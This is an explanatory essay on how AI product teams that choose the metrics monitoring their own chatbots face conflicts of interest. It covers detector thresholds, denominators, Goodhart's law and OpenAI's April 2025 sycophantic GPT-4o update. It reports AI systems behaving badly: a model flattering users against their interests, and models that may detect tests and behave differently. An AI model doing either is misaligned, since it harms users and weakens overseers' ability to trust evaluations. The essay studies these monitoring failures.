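# Conflicts of interest when product teams define the metrics that monitor their own AI

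## How AI products are monitored, and where the conflict of interest arises

Companies that sell AI products usually test them before launch, watch them afterwards, and turn the results into monitoring metrics. A monitoring metric is a number that shows how often or how badly an AI system does harm, such as the share of answers that contain dangerous advice or the number of injuries that customers report in a month. Managers use these metrics to decide whether to launch, repair or withdraw a product, and people outside the company often have little other evidence of the harm it does.

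In many companies, the team responsible for building, launching and growing an AI product also chooses the metrics used to monitor it. The company judges the team's success by the product's release and use, so the team helps evaluate its own work. Medicine, banking and auditing faced versions of this problem before AI companies did.

### Tests before release, monitoring in live use

Before release, engineers give the system a prepared set of questions or tasks in a controlled setting and grade its outputs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the limits of such tests. The same input can produce different outputs on different days, and real users do things that no tester thought of. Some models can detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently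 in ordinary use. Companies therefore also measure the system after release, using logs, user feedback and incident reports. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops and 87 papers, and found that good practice and vocabulary for post-release measurement were still immature. Workshop participants left questions open that included "Who should do monitoring?"

Measurements taken before release feed a release gate, a decision point where a product must meet stated conditions to go forward. Measurements taken in live use feed alerts, which notify someone when a metric crosses a threshold. A threshold is the value of a metric at which a company has said it will act; for the most powerful AI models, it may instead be a described level of capability. Accountants make the same distinction between preventive controls, which stop an unwanted event before it happens, and detective controls, which discover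 it afterwards. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes both in its 2025 *Federal Internal Control Standards* for federal agencies. GAO tells managers to consider prevention first, and adds that the value of a detective control depends on how quickly correction follows.

Two recent gate designs differ in how much they leave to the judgement of the people who want to ship. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), software compares a new version of a product with thresholds on five dimensions of quality. It passes a version that meets all of them, rejects one that falls far short on any dimension (for instance, below 70% of the target), and sends near misses to the engineering team to decide. In *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), each metric is set so that a failure blocks the release, sends it to a human reviewer, or only appears in the report. Failures on a fixed list,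 such as leaked personal data, block the release whatever the settings.

Large technology companies add intermediate steps between the laboratory and full release. Data scientists from Netflix, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other organisations describe one such step, "shadow" evaluation, in *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026). A new model answers the same live questions as the old one, but users see only the old model's answers. The paper also describes guardrail metrics, which measure damage that could justify stopping a launch even when the product has improved on average.

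### From a conversation to a decision

A hypothetical company sells cleaning products and runs a chatbot to answer its customers' questions. Most questions are about deliveries and refunds, but customers occasionally ask whether two products are safe to use together. A wrong answer could put someone in hospital, because mixing bleach with an acidic descaler releases chlorine gas. The company wants to know how often the chatbot gives harmful advice, and to act if that happens too often. Doing this involves seven duties.

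Someone has to define a metric before "harmful advice" can be measured. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the construct, or idea, from the metric that turns it into a number and the criterion for judging whether that number is good or bad. Our company could count dangerous answers as a share of all conversations or of conversations about product safety, or it could count complaints. The same chatbot can look very different depending on which metric the company chooses.

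Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, most of whom build products on models trained by other companies, and found several practical reasons for choosing a metric. One practitioner preferred metrics whose scores he could do something to improve. Another picked a standard accuracy score because it gave colleagues a single figure, even if they did not know what it meant. One team settled on "groundedness", the degree to which an answer rests on the documents a customer has supplied, because the product managers understood it and it was the option they rejected least. These choices were not dishonest, and a metric that no one understands or can act on is of little use. Still, a metric could be chosen for all of these reasons and miss most of the harm.

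The company must also choose a threshold for acting, such as one harmful answer per thousand conversations. That figure is a judgment about how much harm is tolerable in return for a cheap and quick service, and the people who make it may not be the people who are harmed. The threshold is also hard to set in advance. One interviewee said she did not know before release what "good" would look like. An early threshold is therefore partly a guess, and a team with a launch date has some reason to make it lenient.

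The next step is collecting the data. Of the 19 practitioners, 17 described gathering feedback from users, often through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore automated surveys unless they were unhappy. The cleaning company has a worse problem, because a customer who believes confident but wrong advice has no reason to press the thumbs-down button. A random sample of transcripts would catch some of these cases, but it would take many hours to read and intrude somewhat on customers' privacy.

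Before the final division that produces the result, a person or another AI model has to label each transcript as harmful or harmless by following written instructions. These instructions determine, for example, whether an answer is harmful if it is wrong about the descaler but ends with advice to check the product label, so whoever writes them affects the result. Rao and colleagues report that monitors often lack reliable reference answers to check such labels against. Using an AI model as the grader saves labour (three of the 19 practitioners did so), but Chou and colleagues warn of feedback loops in which AI agents end up evaluating themselves.

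A number also needs interpreting. If the rate doubles in April, an update may have made the chatbot worse, or spring cleaning may have brought more questions about chemicals. Chou and colleagues give a similar example from software, where long sessions with a coding assistant could mean that users are delighted or stuck. The available evidence may reasonably support either reading, but one is much more convenient for a team that wants to keep its product running.

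Someone must then decide whether the company should switch the chatbot off, stop it from answering questions about chemicals, or wait for another month of data. The interviews suggest that teams often make no one responsible for this decision. A researcher at a maker of case-management software had asked colleagues whether they would pull the product over bad scores, and reported that "no one answers". A data scientist said that when problems surface late in development, the team launches anyway and promises to deal with them later. Nineteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but they do show that a company can monitor a metric without tying any decision to it.

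The last duty is to publish the results or change the rules. Somebody decides who hears about the April figure, and somebody can redefine "harmful" or raise the threshold in May. A written record makes such changes visible, but only six of the 19 practitioners described documenting and sharing their evaluation practices. Participants in the NIST workshops saw few incentives for companies to report incidents at all. The fixed list of checks in *AGO AI Quality Gate* is a partial safeguard because a team cannot switch off those checks by relabelling a metric as "report only", although somebody still decides what goes on the list.

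A company could give all seven duties to one group or divide them among several. These groups could include the safety team, whose job is to find and reduce harm, and outside assessors, which are separate organisations that test the developer's systems or check its claims.

| Duty | Who could hold it inside the company | Who could hold it outside |
|---|---|---|
| Define the metric | Product team or safety team | A regulator or standards body |
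| Set the threshold | Product team, safety team or executives; the board for the gravest harms | A regulator |
| Collect the data | Product team, which usually runs the logs; a safety team with its own access | An outside assessor with access to the logs |
| Compute the result | Data scientists in either team | An outside assessor working from the same data |
| Interpret the result | Product team or safety team | An outside assessor |
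| Decide what to do | Product managers, executives or the board | A regulator with power to order a withdrawal |
| Publish the results or change the rules | Executives or the board; in small firms, often the product team | A regulator that sets reporting duties or must approve changes |

Companies let product teams define the metrics because those teams know the system best, including what users ask of it and where it tends to fail. They can also respond to a bad result faster than anyone else.

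### Conflict of interest as a property of the situation

A conflict of interest is a situation in which another interest could sway someone's judgement on a duty, whether or not it does. People most often miss the second half of this definition, which comes from professional ethics. In medicine, the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* describes a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about a primary one. Primary interests include the welfare of patients and the integrity of research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends, and most of them are legitimate. The American Bar Association's model *Rule 1.7* sets a comparable test for lawyers, who have a conflict where there is a "significant risk" that a personal interest will materially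 limit their work for a client.

For the chatbot, the primary interest is measuring its harm accurately. The product team's secondary interests are the launch, the growth figures, perhaps a bonus, and pride in their work. Saying that the team has a conflict of interest describes its position and doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. The National Academies point to research suggesting that even small gifts can affect decisions, and that people may not notice the influence on themselves. A team could therefore end up with a flattering metric through a series of choices that each seemed sensible.

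The National Academies gave doctors two reasons to consider the incentives of whoever makes a decision, as well as the decision itself. Many of the people affected cannot assess the decision, and experts may be able to do so only after the damage. Many decisions are also close calls, with plausible reasons on each side, so whether people accept them depends on whether they can trust the person who decided. The same reasons apply to an honest product manager, who might argue that people should judge the metric and ignore the team's incentives. The wrong answer that ends with "check the label" is a close call of this kind, and a monitoring programme may contain thousands.

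Product teams also suffer when their product hurts people, which makes the conflict milder than it might look. But a company loses business over the harm that customers notice and trace back to its chatbot, which may be a small part of the total. Commercial goals can also influence the earlier choice of which metrics to use. Chou and colleagues disagreed among themselves about how to limit the number of metrics, and some of them focused on measuring how each metric relates to goals such as long-term user retention and revenue. This makes sense for metrics of convenience or speed. If a company applied the same test to metrics of harm, it would be using commercial goals to choose the metrics meant to protect users.

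Some hard choices about the chatbot involve no conflict of interest. Safety and helpfulness are both proper aims, but they can clash. A bot that refuses all questions about chemicals will never recommend a dangerous mixture, and it will also fail a customer who has just splashed descaler in one eye. The National Academies call a clash between two primary interests a conflict of obligation, and giving the decision to a more independent person does not remove it. Where there is a conflict of interest, moving a duty from the product team to someone else changes the strength and direction of the incentives involved but seldom removes them. Safety staff are paid by the same company, executives answer for its revenue, and an outside assessor may hope for another contract.

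### Separation of duties

Bookkeepers have long handled this sort of problem through separation of duties, which the Pharaoh's scribes already practiced. It divides a task among people with different interests so that no one both does the work and certifies it. The State of Arizona's *General Internal Controls* (2015) states that, as far as practicable, no one person should control all parts of a financial transaction.

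In the standard example of separation of duties, one clerk approves a payment to a supplier and a different clerk makes it. A clerk who did both could invent a supplier and pay the money to a friend. With two clerks, the fraud requires an accomplice, and the second clerk may catch an honest mistake before the money is sent. The Utah State Auditor's *Separation of Duties* explains that state law keeps the roles of town clerk and treasurer separate, and that neither officer should supervise the other, because a supervisor could override the check.

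GAO says that authority over a transaction, custody of the assets, and the accounting for them should be kept separate. For the chatbot, the rough equivalents are the power to release it, control of its logs, and the computation of the harm rate. GAO acknowledges that two people can collude, and that some offices have too few staff to divide the work, in which case managers need other controls. The staffing limit matters for AI because some of the practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed worked in organisations of fewer than five people.

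The two clerks can both read the amount on a supplier's invoice, but there is no equivalent record of how much harmful advice an AI product gives. A second team that recomputes the rate with the product team's definition, sample and grading instructions will get the same number.

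## How the choice of metric, threshold and denominator changes the result

Changing a metric's definition, detector or denominator can make a chatbot look ten times safer while it harms as many people as before. Suppose the cleaning company's chatbot now holds 1,000,000 conversations a month and gives harmful advice in 1,000 of them. The staff don't know the second figure because they cannot read a million transcripts. They use a detector, software that scores each conversation for signs of harm and flags those above a cut-off.

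### Moving the detector's cut-off

Recall and false-positive rate measure how well a detector works. Recall is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations it flags. Raising the cut-off score lowers both, because fewer conversations of either kind score high enough to be flagged.

Suppose a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate at a low cut-off, and 50% recall and a 0.05% false-positive rate at a high one. At the low cut-off, it finds 900 of the 1,000 harmful conversations but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. At the high cut-off, it finds 500 harmful conversations and flags about 500 harmless ones.

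| | Low cut-off | High cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations found | 900 | 500 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 100 | 500 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 9,990 | about 500 |
| Total flagged | 10,890 | about 1,000 |
| Dashboard showing all flags | 1.09% | 0.10% |
| Dashboard showing only cases that staff confirm | 0.09% | 0.05% |

If the company raised the cut-off at the end of March, its April dashboard would show a 91% fall in flagged conversations, even though customers would be in as much danger as before and the detector would miss five times as many harmful conversations. If the company counted only the cases that staff read and confirmed, the dashboard would still show a 44% fall.

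Changing the cut-off could also determine whether the company acts. Suppose its threshold for acting is one harmful conversation per thousand, which is also the true rate. The low cut-off flags 10.9 conversations per thousand, which exceeds the threshold and triggers action. The high cut-off flags almost exactly one per thousand, and half of the flagged conversations are harmless.

The team might have good reasons to prefer the high cut-off. If each transcript takes two minutes to read, checking 10,890 takes about 360 hours and checking 1,000 takes about 33. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the same trade-off in detecting signs of mental distress among ChatGPT users. OpenAI has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of rare cases.

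Statisticians can undo the effect of the cut-off if they know both error rates. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain the method as they apply it at Pinterest, where they estimate what share of views go to content that breaks the platform's rules. The measured rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

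measured rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

For the chatbot, the low cut-off gives (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 0.1%. The high cut-off gives (0.09995% − 0.05%) ÷ (50% − 0.05%), which is also 0.1%. The choice of cut-off therefore need not affect the reported rate in principle, but small errors in the inputs can change the result greatly. If the staff took the false-positive rate at the low cut-off to be 1.05% instead of 1%, they would calculate a true rate of 0.04%, less than half the real one.

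Measuring recall is harder than checking for false alarms. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), a study of the European Union's rules for online platforms, points out that reviewers can find false alarms by reading a sample of what the detector flagged, but to find misses they have to search everything it did not flag. A team that skips this search can truthfully report that it knows of no misses. At the high cut-off, the company's reviewers would have to read about 2,000 unflagged transcripts to expect to find one miss, and at the low cut-off nearly 10,000.

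### When the metric has no category for the harm

A detector can also miss a problem because its designers gave it no way to record it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An AI model graded test conversations on whether the chatbot understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. A separate automatic gate decided whether each conversation passed. The gate reported no failures in a batch of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

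The AI grader had detected many such problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described faults in the contents of the cart or in the step where customers confirm an order, and the grader filed 113 of them under "brand voice", the only category broad enough to include them. It also used this category for a test scenario in which a customer mentions a dairy allergy after filling the cart and asks to confirm the order anyway. None of the notes affected the gate, because the engineers had not connected it to the grades. The gate failed a conversation only when the chatbot crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

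Zhang and colleagues examined only one product, so their figures may not hold elsewhere. Nothing in their account suggests that anyone wanted to hide defects, and a seller can reasonably care about intent, voice and personalisation. But the resulting zero was worse than a merely inaccurate figure, because a gate that never fails anything produces the same reading for a perfect chatbot and a dangerous one, and no formula can correct that.

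### Choosing what to divide by

The cleaning company must also decide how to express its 1,000 harmful cases as a rate. They make up 0.1% of conversations. If the average conversation has ten messages and each harmful conversation contains one harmful message, they make up 0.01% of messages. If 200,000 people use the chatbot in a month and each case happened to a different person, they affected 0.5% of users. The company could then truthfully announce that 99.99% of its chatbot's messages were free of harmful advice, even though one user in 200 had received some.

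The share of users who received bad advice could also be much lower. If all of it went to the same 100 people, the share would be 0.05%, although those people would be in far more danger.

OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT show a similar gap. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These figures measure users' apparent distress, not harm caused by the chatbot. OpenAI published both sets of percentages, but a company that published only the share of messages would have reported accurate figures five to seven times smaller than the share of users.

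The right denominator depends on the purpose. An engineer comparing two versions of a model can use the share of messages, while a health official estimating how many people need help can use the share of users. Dobi and colleagues measure violations at Pinterest as a share of views and describe the share of daily users who saw at least one violation as a useful additional measure. They leave a full treatment of the user measure for later, partly because it requires combining data for each user.

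Counting by message can also miss harm that depends on what came before. The customer with the dairy allergy sent an ordinary request to confirm an order, and it was dangerous only because of what was already in the cart. OpenAI made a similar point in May 2026 about self-harm and violence, where signs of risk can be spread over several messages.

A harm rate can mislead when the product grows, even if the definition of its denominator stays the same. If the company adds parcel tracking to the chatbot, and customers hold another million harmless conversations about deliveries each month, the harm rate halves from 0.1% to 0.05%, but the chatbot still gives 1,000 dangerous answers a month. A product team whose job is to increase use will therefore tend to improve this metric without making anyone safer, which is a good reason to publish the count beside the rate.

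### Picking the best of several results

Most companies track more than one metric, which gives them a choice of results to report. Suppose an update to the chatbot has no effect on safety at all. Because every metric contains some random variation, each has a small chance, *a*, of showing a convincing improvement by luck. The chance that it does not is 1 − *a*. If the company has *k* metrics and luck on one has no bearing on the others, the chance that none of them improves is (1 − *a*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance that at least one improves is therefore:

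1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*

If an update has no effect and a team tests ten independent metrics at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant change is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With 20 metrics, it is 64%. A team that reports whichever metric improved will therefore often report an improvement from an update that did nothing.

Metrics usually overlap, which reduces the chance that at least one will improve by luck. Ten metrics that always moved together would offer no more chances than one. *Using multiple outcomes in intervention studies* (Bishop, 2023) shows how to calculate an effective number of independent measures. Six measures with a correlation of 0.8 count as about 2.8, and the chance of a lucky improvement falls from 26% to roughly 13%. However, six such metrics also provide much less independent evidence than they seem to.

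In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated researchers who could choose between two outcome measures or average them, collect more data after a first look, adjust for participants' gender, and leave out one of three experimental conditions. Each choice is common and often defensible. Together, these choices raised the chance of a false finding from 5% to 61%. In a real experiment, Simmons and colleagues used such choices to report that students became nearly a year and a half younger after hearing the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four". A product team has similar freedom when it extends a test by a week or leaves out one type of customer.

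Statisticians can compensate by requiring stronger evidence for each metric. With ten metrics, for example, dividing the 5% standard by ten keeps the overall chance of a lucky result below 5%. But this works only if they know how many metrics the team tried, and a reader who sees only the successful one cannot know that.

Selection also inflates the size of a result. Suppose ten versions of the chatbot are equally safe, each giving an acceptable answer to 80% of questions in the long run. On a random test of 400 questions, a score will typically land about two percentage points above or below 80%. The best of the ten scores will average about 83%, because the top-scoring version is usually the luckiest. If the team retests that version on new questions, its score will tend to fall back to 80%. The same inflation occurs when a developer tries many private variants of a model and submits only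 the best to a public leaderboard.

If all ten versions answer the same questions, their chance errors are more similar, so picking the highest score inflates the result less. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the best score would average about 81.4%. But if the shared questions happen to be easy, all ten scores will be too high, and the team can detect this only by testing on different questions.

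### Goodhart's law

A measure can become less reliable by chance, but also because people are trying to improve its value. In the early 1970s many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 the relationship with income had broken down for many measures of money, most severely for those the banks had chosen.

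In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls remarking that a stable statistical pattern tends to break down once someone starts using it "for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway joke based on limited evidence, but social scientists adopted it as a law. He adds that authorities often want to show they have met the targets they set, so they may be reluctant to intervene when they see others manipulating the result, a problem that matters for anyone who monitors their own work.

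*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which a measure can diverge from its goal. In the first, called regressional, choosing the highest score also selects for luck, as with the ten chatbots. No choice of metric avoids this completely, because every inexact measure contains some error.

In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, a measure that normally tracks the goal stops doing so when someone pushes it to an extreme. Answers that mention the product label may usually be safer, but if the chatbot adds a label warning even to replies about parcel delivery, customers will learn to skip it. In the causal variant, someone changes the metric without changing what it was supposed to track. If the company hides its complaint form, complaints will fall even though customers are injured as often as before.

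The adversarial variant involves people with different goals. Suppose the company offers the product team a bonus for a low harm rate, and the team starts sending difficult chemical questions to an email address outside the monitoring system. The bonus has then created the problem, just as a bounty on cobras in colonial India is said to have led people to breed them.

The damage done by optimizing a metric depends on the kind of error in it. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a metric too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on how often very large gaps occur between the metric and the goal. If such gaps are rare enough, an outstanding score still usually reflects a good product, but if they are more common, the highest scores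 may come mainly from the gaps. A harm metric that counts a fatal answer and a slightly unhelpful one as equal errors could plausibly have very large gaps this often.

### Paying for what is easy to measure

Bonuses can distort a team's work even if nobody tampers with the figures. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models workers who divide their time among several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. It gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores, and who might neglect curiosity and creative thinking because standardised tests do not measure them.

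In the model, a worker's wage is β + α*x*, where β is a fixed salary, *x* is measured performance and α is the bonus per unit of performance. Suppose two tasks are equally tiring per hour, but only one is measured. If α is above zero, only the measured task earns a bonus, so the worker abandons the other. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to set α at zero and pay only the fixed salary, however accurately the other task is measured.

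The result assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and will divide that work as their employer wishes. This seems plausible for many engineers, but less so for a founder whose wealth depends on growth. If the assumption holds, strong bonuses for launches and user numbers will draw effort away from reducing harms that the company measures badly, even when the team cares about safety.

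Besides weaker bonuses, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another, with strong incentives only in the first. An AI company would then pay product staff partly for growth and safety staff a fixed salary. This economic argument for separating duties does not assume that anyone is dishonest. But the remedy works only where the company can separate the tasks, and much of a chatbot's safety depends on small design decisions that product engineers make every day.

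In these examples, the employer chooses what to measure. A product team that chooses its own metric can pick one that already looks good, which is easier than redirecting its effort.

### Sincere bias and deliberate gaming

Metric capture happens when a measure drifts towards what suits the people it measures. They may game the measure deliberately, or their interests may affect judgements they believe are fair. The dashboards may look identical in both cases, but a company needs different safeguards for each.

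*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested sincere bias with 98 business students. Each student took one side of a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident, and both sides received the same 27 pages of evidence. Before negotiating, the students predicted what a judge had awarded, with a reward for getting close. Even so, plaintiffs' predictions were on average $21,783 higher than defendants'. In earlier experiments with the same design, plaintiffs' predictions were almost twice as high as defendants'.

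Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. Babcock and colleagues describe an older experiment that is closer to grading chatbot transcripts. Students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a rough football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Each group counted more fouls by the opposing team than that team's own students did.

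Students may be more easily swayed than professionals, but Babcock and colleagues cite similar findings for experienced trial lawyers and for negotiators of teachers' contracts. Other researchers have run experiments on auditors. AI monitoring is ambiguous enough for such a bias to matter. When OpenAI asked mental health clinicians whether ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

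Asking participants to list the weaknesses in their own case before they made a prediction reduced the average gap to $4,676 and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%. Telling participants about the bias did not help. They expected the other side to be biased and thought themselves immune. A product team could list weaknesses too, by writing down how its preferred metric might miss harm before it sees any results. The experiment involved only 49 pairs, so the effect in a company could be much smaller, but the exercise takes almost no time or money.

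A company can also hide from graders which version of the chatbot produced an answer, and have people outside the product team judge close calls. It should check favourable results as carefully as unfavourable ones. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues treat unusual rises in the violation rate as suspect until someone has rechecked the labels. This is statistically sound, because labelling errors push the rate of a rare violation upwards. But a team with a launch at stake could use the same rule and end up correcting only the errors that make its product look worse.

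The people involved can't always tell bias from gaming. In *False-Positive Citations* (2018), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn recall that many researchers, themselves included, admitted to dropping measures or participants to reach a significant result. They knew it was wrong but thought of it as a minor offence, like jaywalking.

A self-criticism exercise will not stop someone who is deliberately gaming a metric. Simmons and colleagues proposed that researchers disclose every measure they collect, but acknowledged that this would not prevent wilful deception. To catch gaming, a company needs evidence that the product team does not control, such as a random sample of conversations that someone else draws from the raw logs. Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest record each day's sample, labels, policy and software versions so that a reviewer can trace any change in the figures. They also keep the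 AI model that labels the sample separate from the models that enforce the rules. But Pinterest does not publish the absolute rates for sensitive policies, which limits what an outsider can check.

Pre-specification means fixing the metric, data, threshold and analysis in a dated record before anyone sees the results. It gives a sincere team fewer chances to talk itself into a convenient choice and lets a reviewer notice if a less sincere team later changes the plan. But a team can look at the results privately before writing the plan, or pre-specify a metric it knows will miss the harm. The ordering chatbot's gate would have recorded no failures in those 100 conversations no matter how early its designers had written the rules.

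## Product metrics that missed harm to users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Its pre-release checks did not test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when this is bad for them. The update did well on the metrics OpenAI did use. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

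OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran on a new model. Staff first tested it on prepared questions about mathematics, coding and general chat. They also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered malicious users and sensitive topics such as suicide. Expert testers then talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Finally, the company ran an A/B test, in which different groups of users got different versions of the model, and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and patterns of use.

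The prepared tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on their impressions, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI now says that decision was wrong, and its account does not name any individual who made it.

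Users' ratings were a poor check on OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o because OpenAI had also used ratings to train it. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's responses and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI combines several scores, for qualities such as correctness and safety, and in this update it added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy. If users reward flattery, training on the new score would make the model more flattering, and an A/B test based on users' approval would count that as an improvement. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

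OpenAI's choice was easier to defend before the launch than after it. The testers' complaint was vague, and some were more concerned about tone and style than about danger to users. A company that let every such complaint block a release would release very little. But OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. They were also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process.

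Cost was probably not the obstacle to testing for sycophancy. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, writes in *Moral hazard*, DT Next's reprint of his New York Times essay, that a sycophancy test can cost less than $10 in computing power. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic developed one in 2022.

### How usage figures weighed in the decision

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. Four employees said that the version OpenAI chose, known internally as HH, stood out in an A/B test partly because users were more likely to return to it the next day.

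The measure of how often users returned to ChatGPT came from OpenAI's product side. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told reporters that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. Some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

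The doubts came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member said the team had found that HH felt off, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI, however, wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test finding, which would mean that OpenAI's release process did not record a problem its staff had recognised.

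Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told reporters that the company looks at whether users return, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. This is reasonable for someone who comes back for help with a spreadsheet. But someone who believes the chatbot is revealing the secrets of the universe will also come back, and a return rate counts both as successes.

OpenAI already had some evidence that heavy use could be a bad sign. In late 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. Those who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already unhappy may have turned to the chatbot more.

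The safety researchers suggested encouraging people to take breaks during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed. OpenAI adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The colleagues may have been right about the study, but a reminder to take a break is likely to reduce use, so a company that measures its success by use has a reason to judge the evidence for such reminders harshly.

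Withdrawing HH did not solve the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. The company did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how common such crises were, or whether ChatGPT caused them. OpenAI did not know how common they were either. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death in April, sued the company. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could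 weaken in long conversations.

### What OpenAI changed

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality issues, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. Under these rules, concerns from testers like those who doubted HH should carry more weight, although OpenAI still decides which concerns are serious enough to block a launch.

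GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, was less validating and more likely to challenge delusions. OpenAI also introduced break reminders and began searching conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over many messages.

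The pressure to increase use remained. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer model was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users 5% by the end of the year. When OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o completely in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported protests from people who found its replacement cold. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune estimated at about 100,000 people. Their preference deserved consideration, but the A/B test had already shown that users could prefer a model that OpenAI would soon judge unsafe to keep.

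### Counting users in distress

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. It gave figures for psychosis, mania and emotional attachment, and estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly 1.2 million people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* noted that OpenAI's percentages implied that millions of people a week were showing emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. The exact total is unclear because some people appear in more than one category.

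OpenAI's safety systems team, led by Johannes Heidecke, analysed the sample, so the people responsible for ChatGPT's growth did not do all the measuring. Outside clinicians also reviewed the definitions, but OpenAI wrote them, controlled the conversation data and decided what to publish.

OpenAI's figures depend on how it defined each category. The 0.15% of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, whereas the corresponding 0.05% of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The 0.07% for psychosis and mania leaves out isolated delusions, which OpenAI classifies as a less severe signal. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company might be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. But that range describes a lasting vulnerability, and OpenAI counted signs that appeared in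 a single week, so the difference does not mean that OpenAI miscounted.

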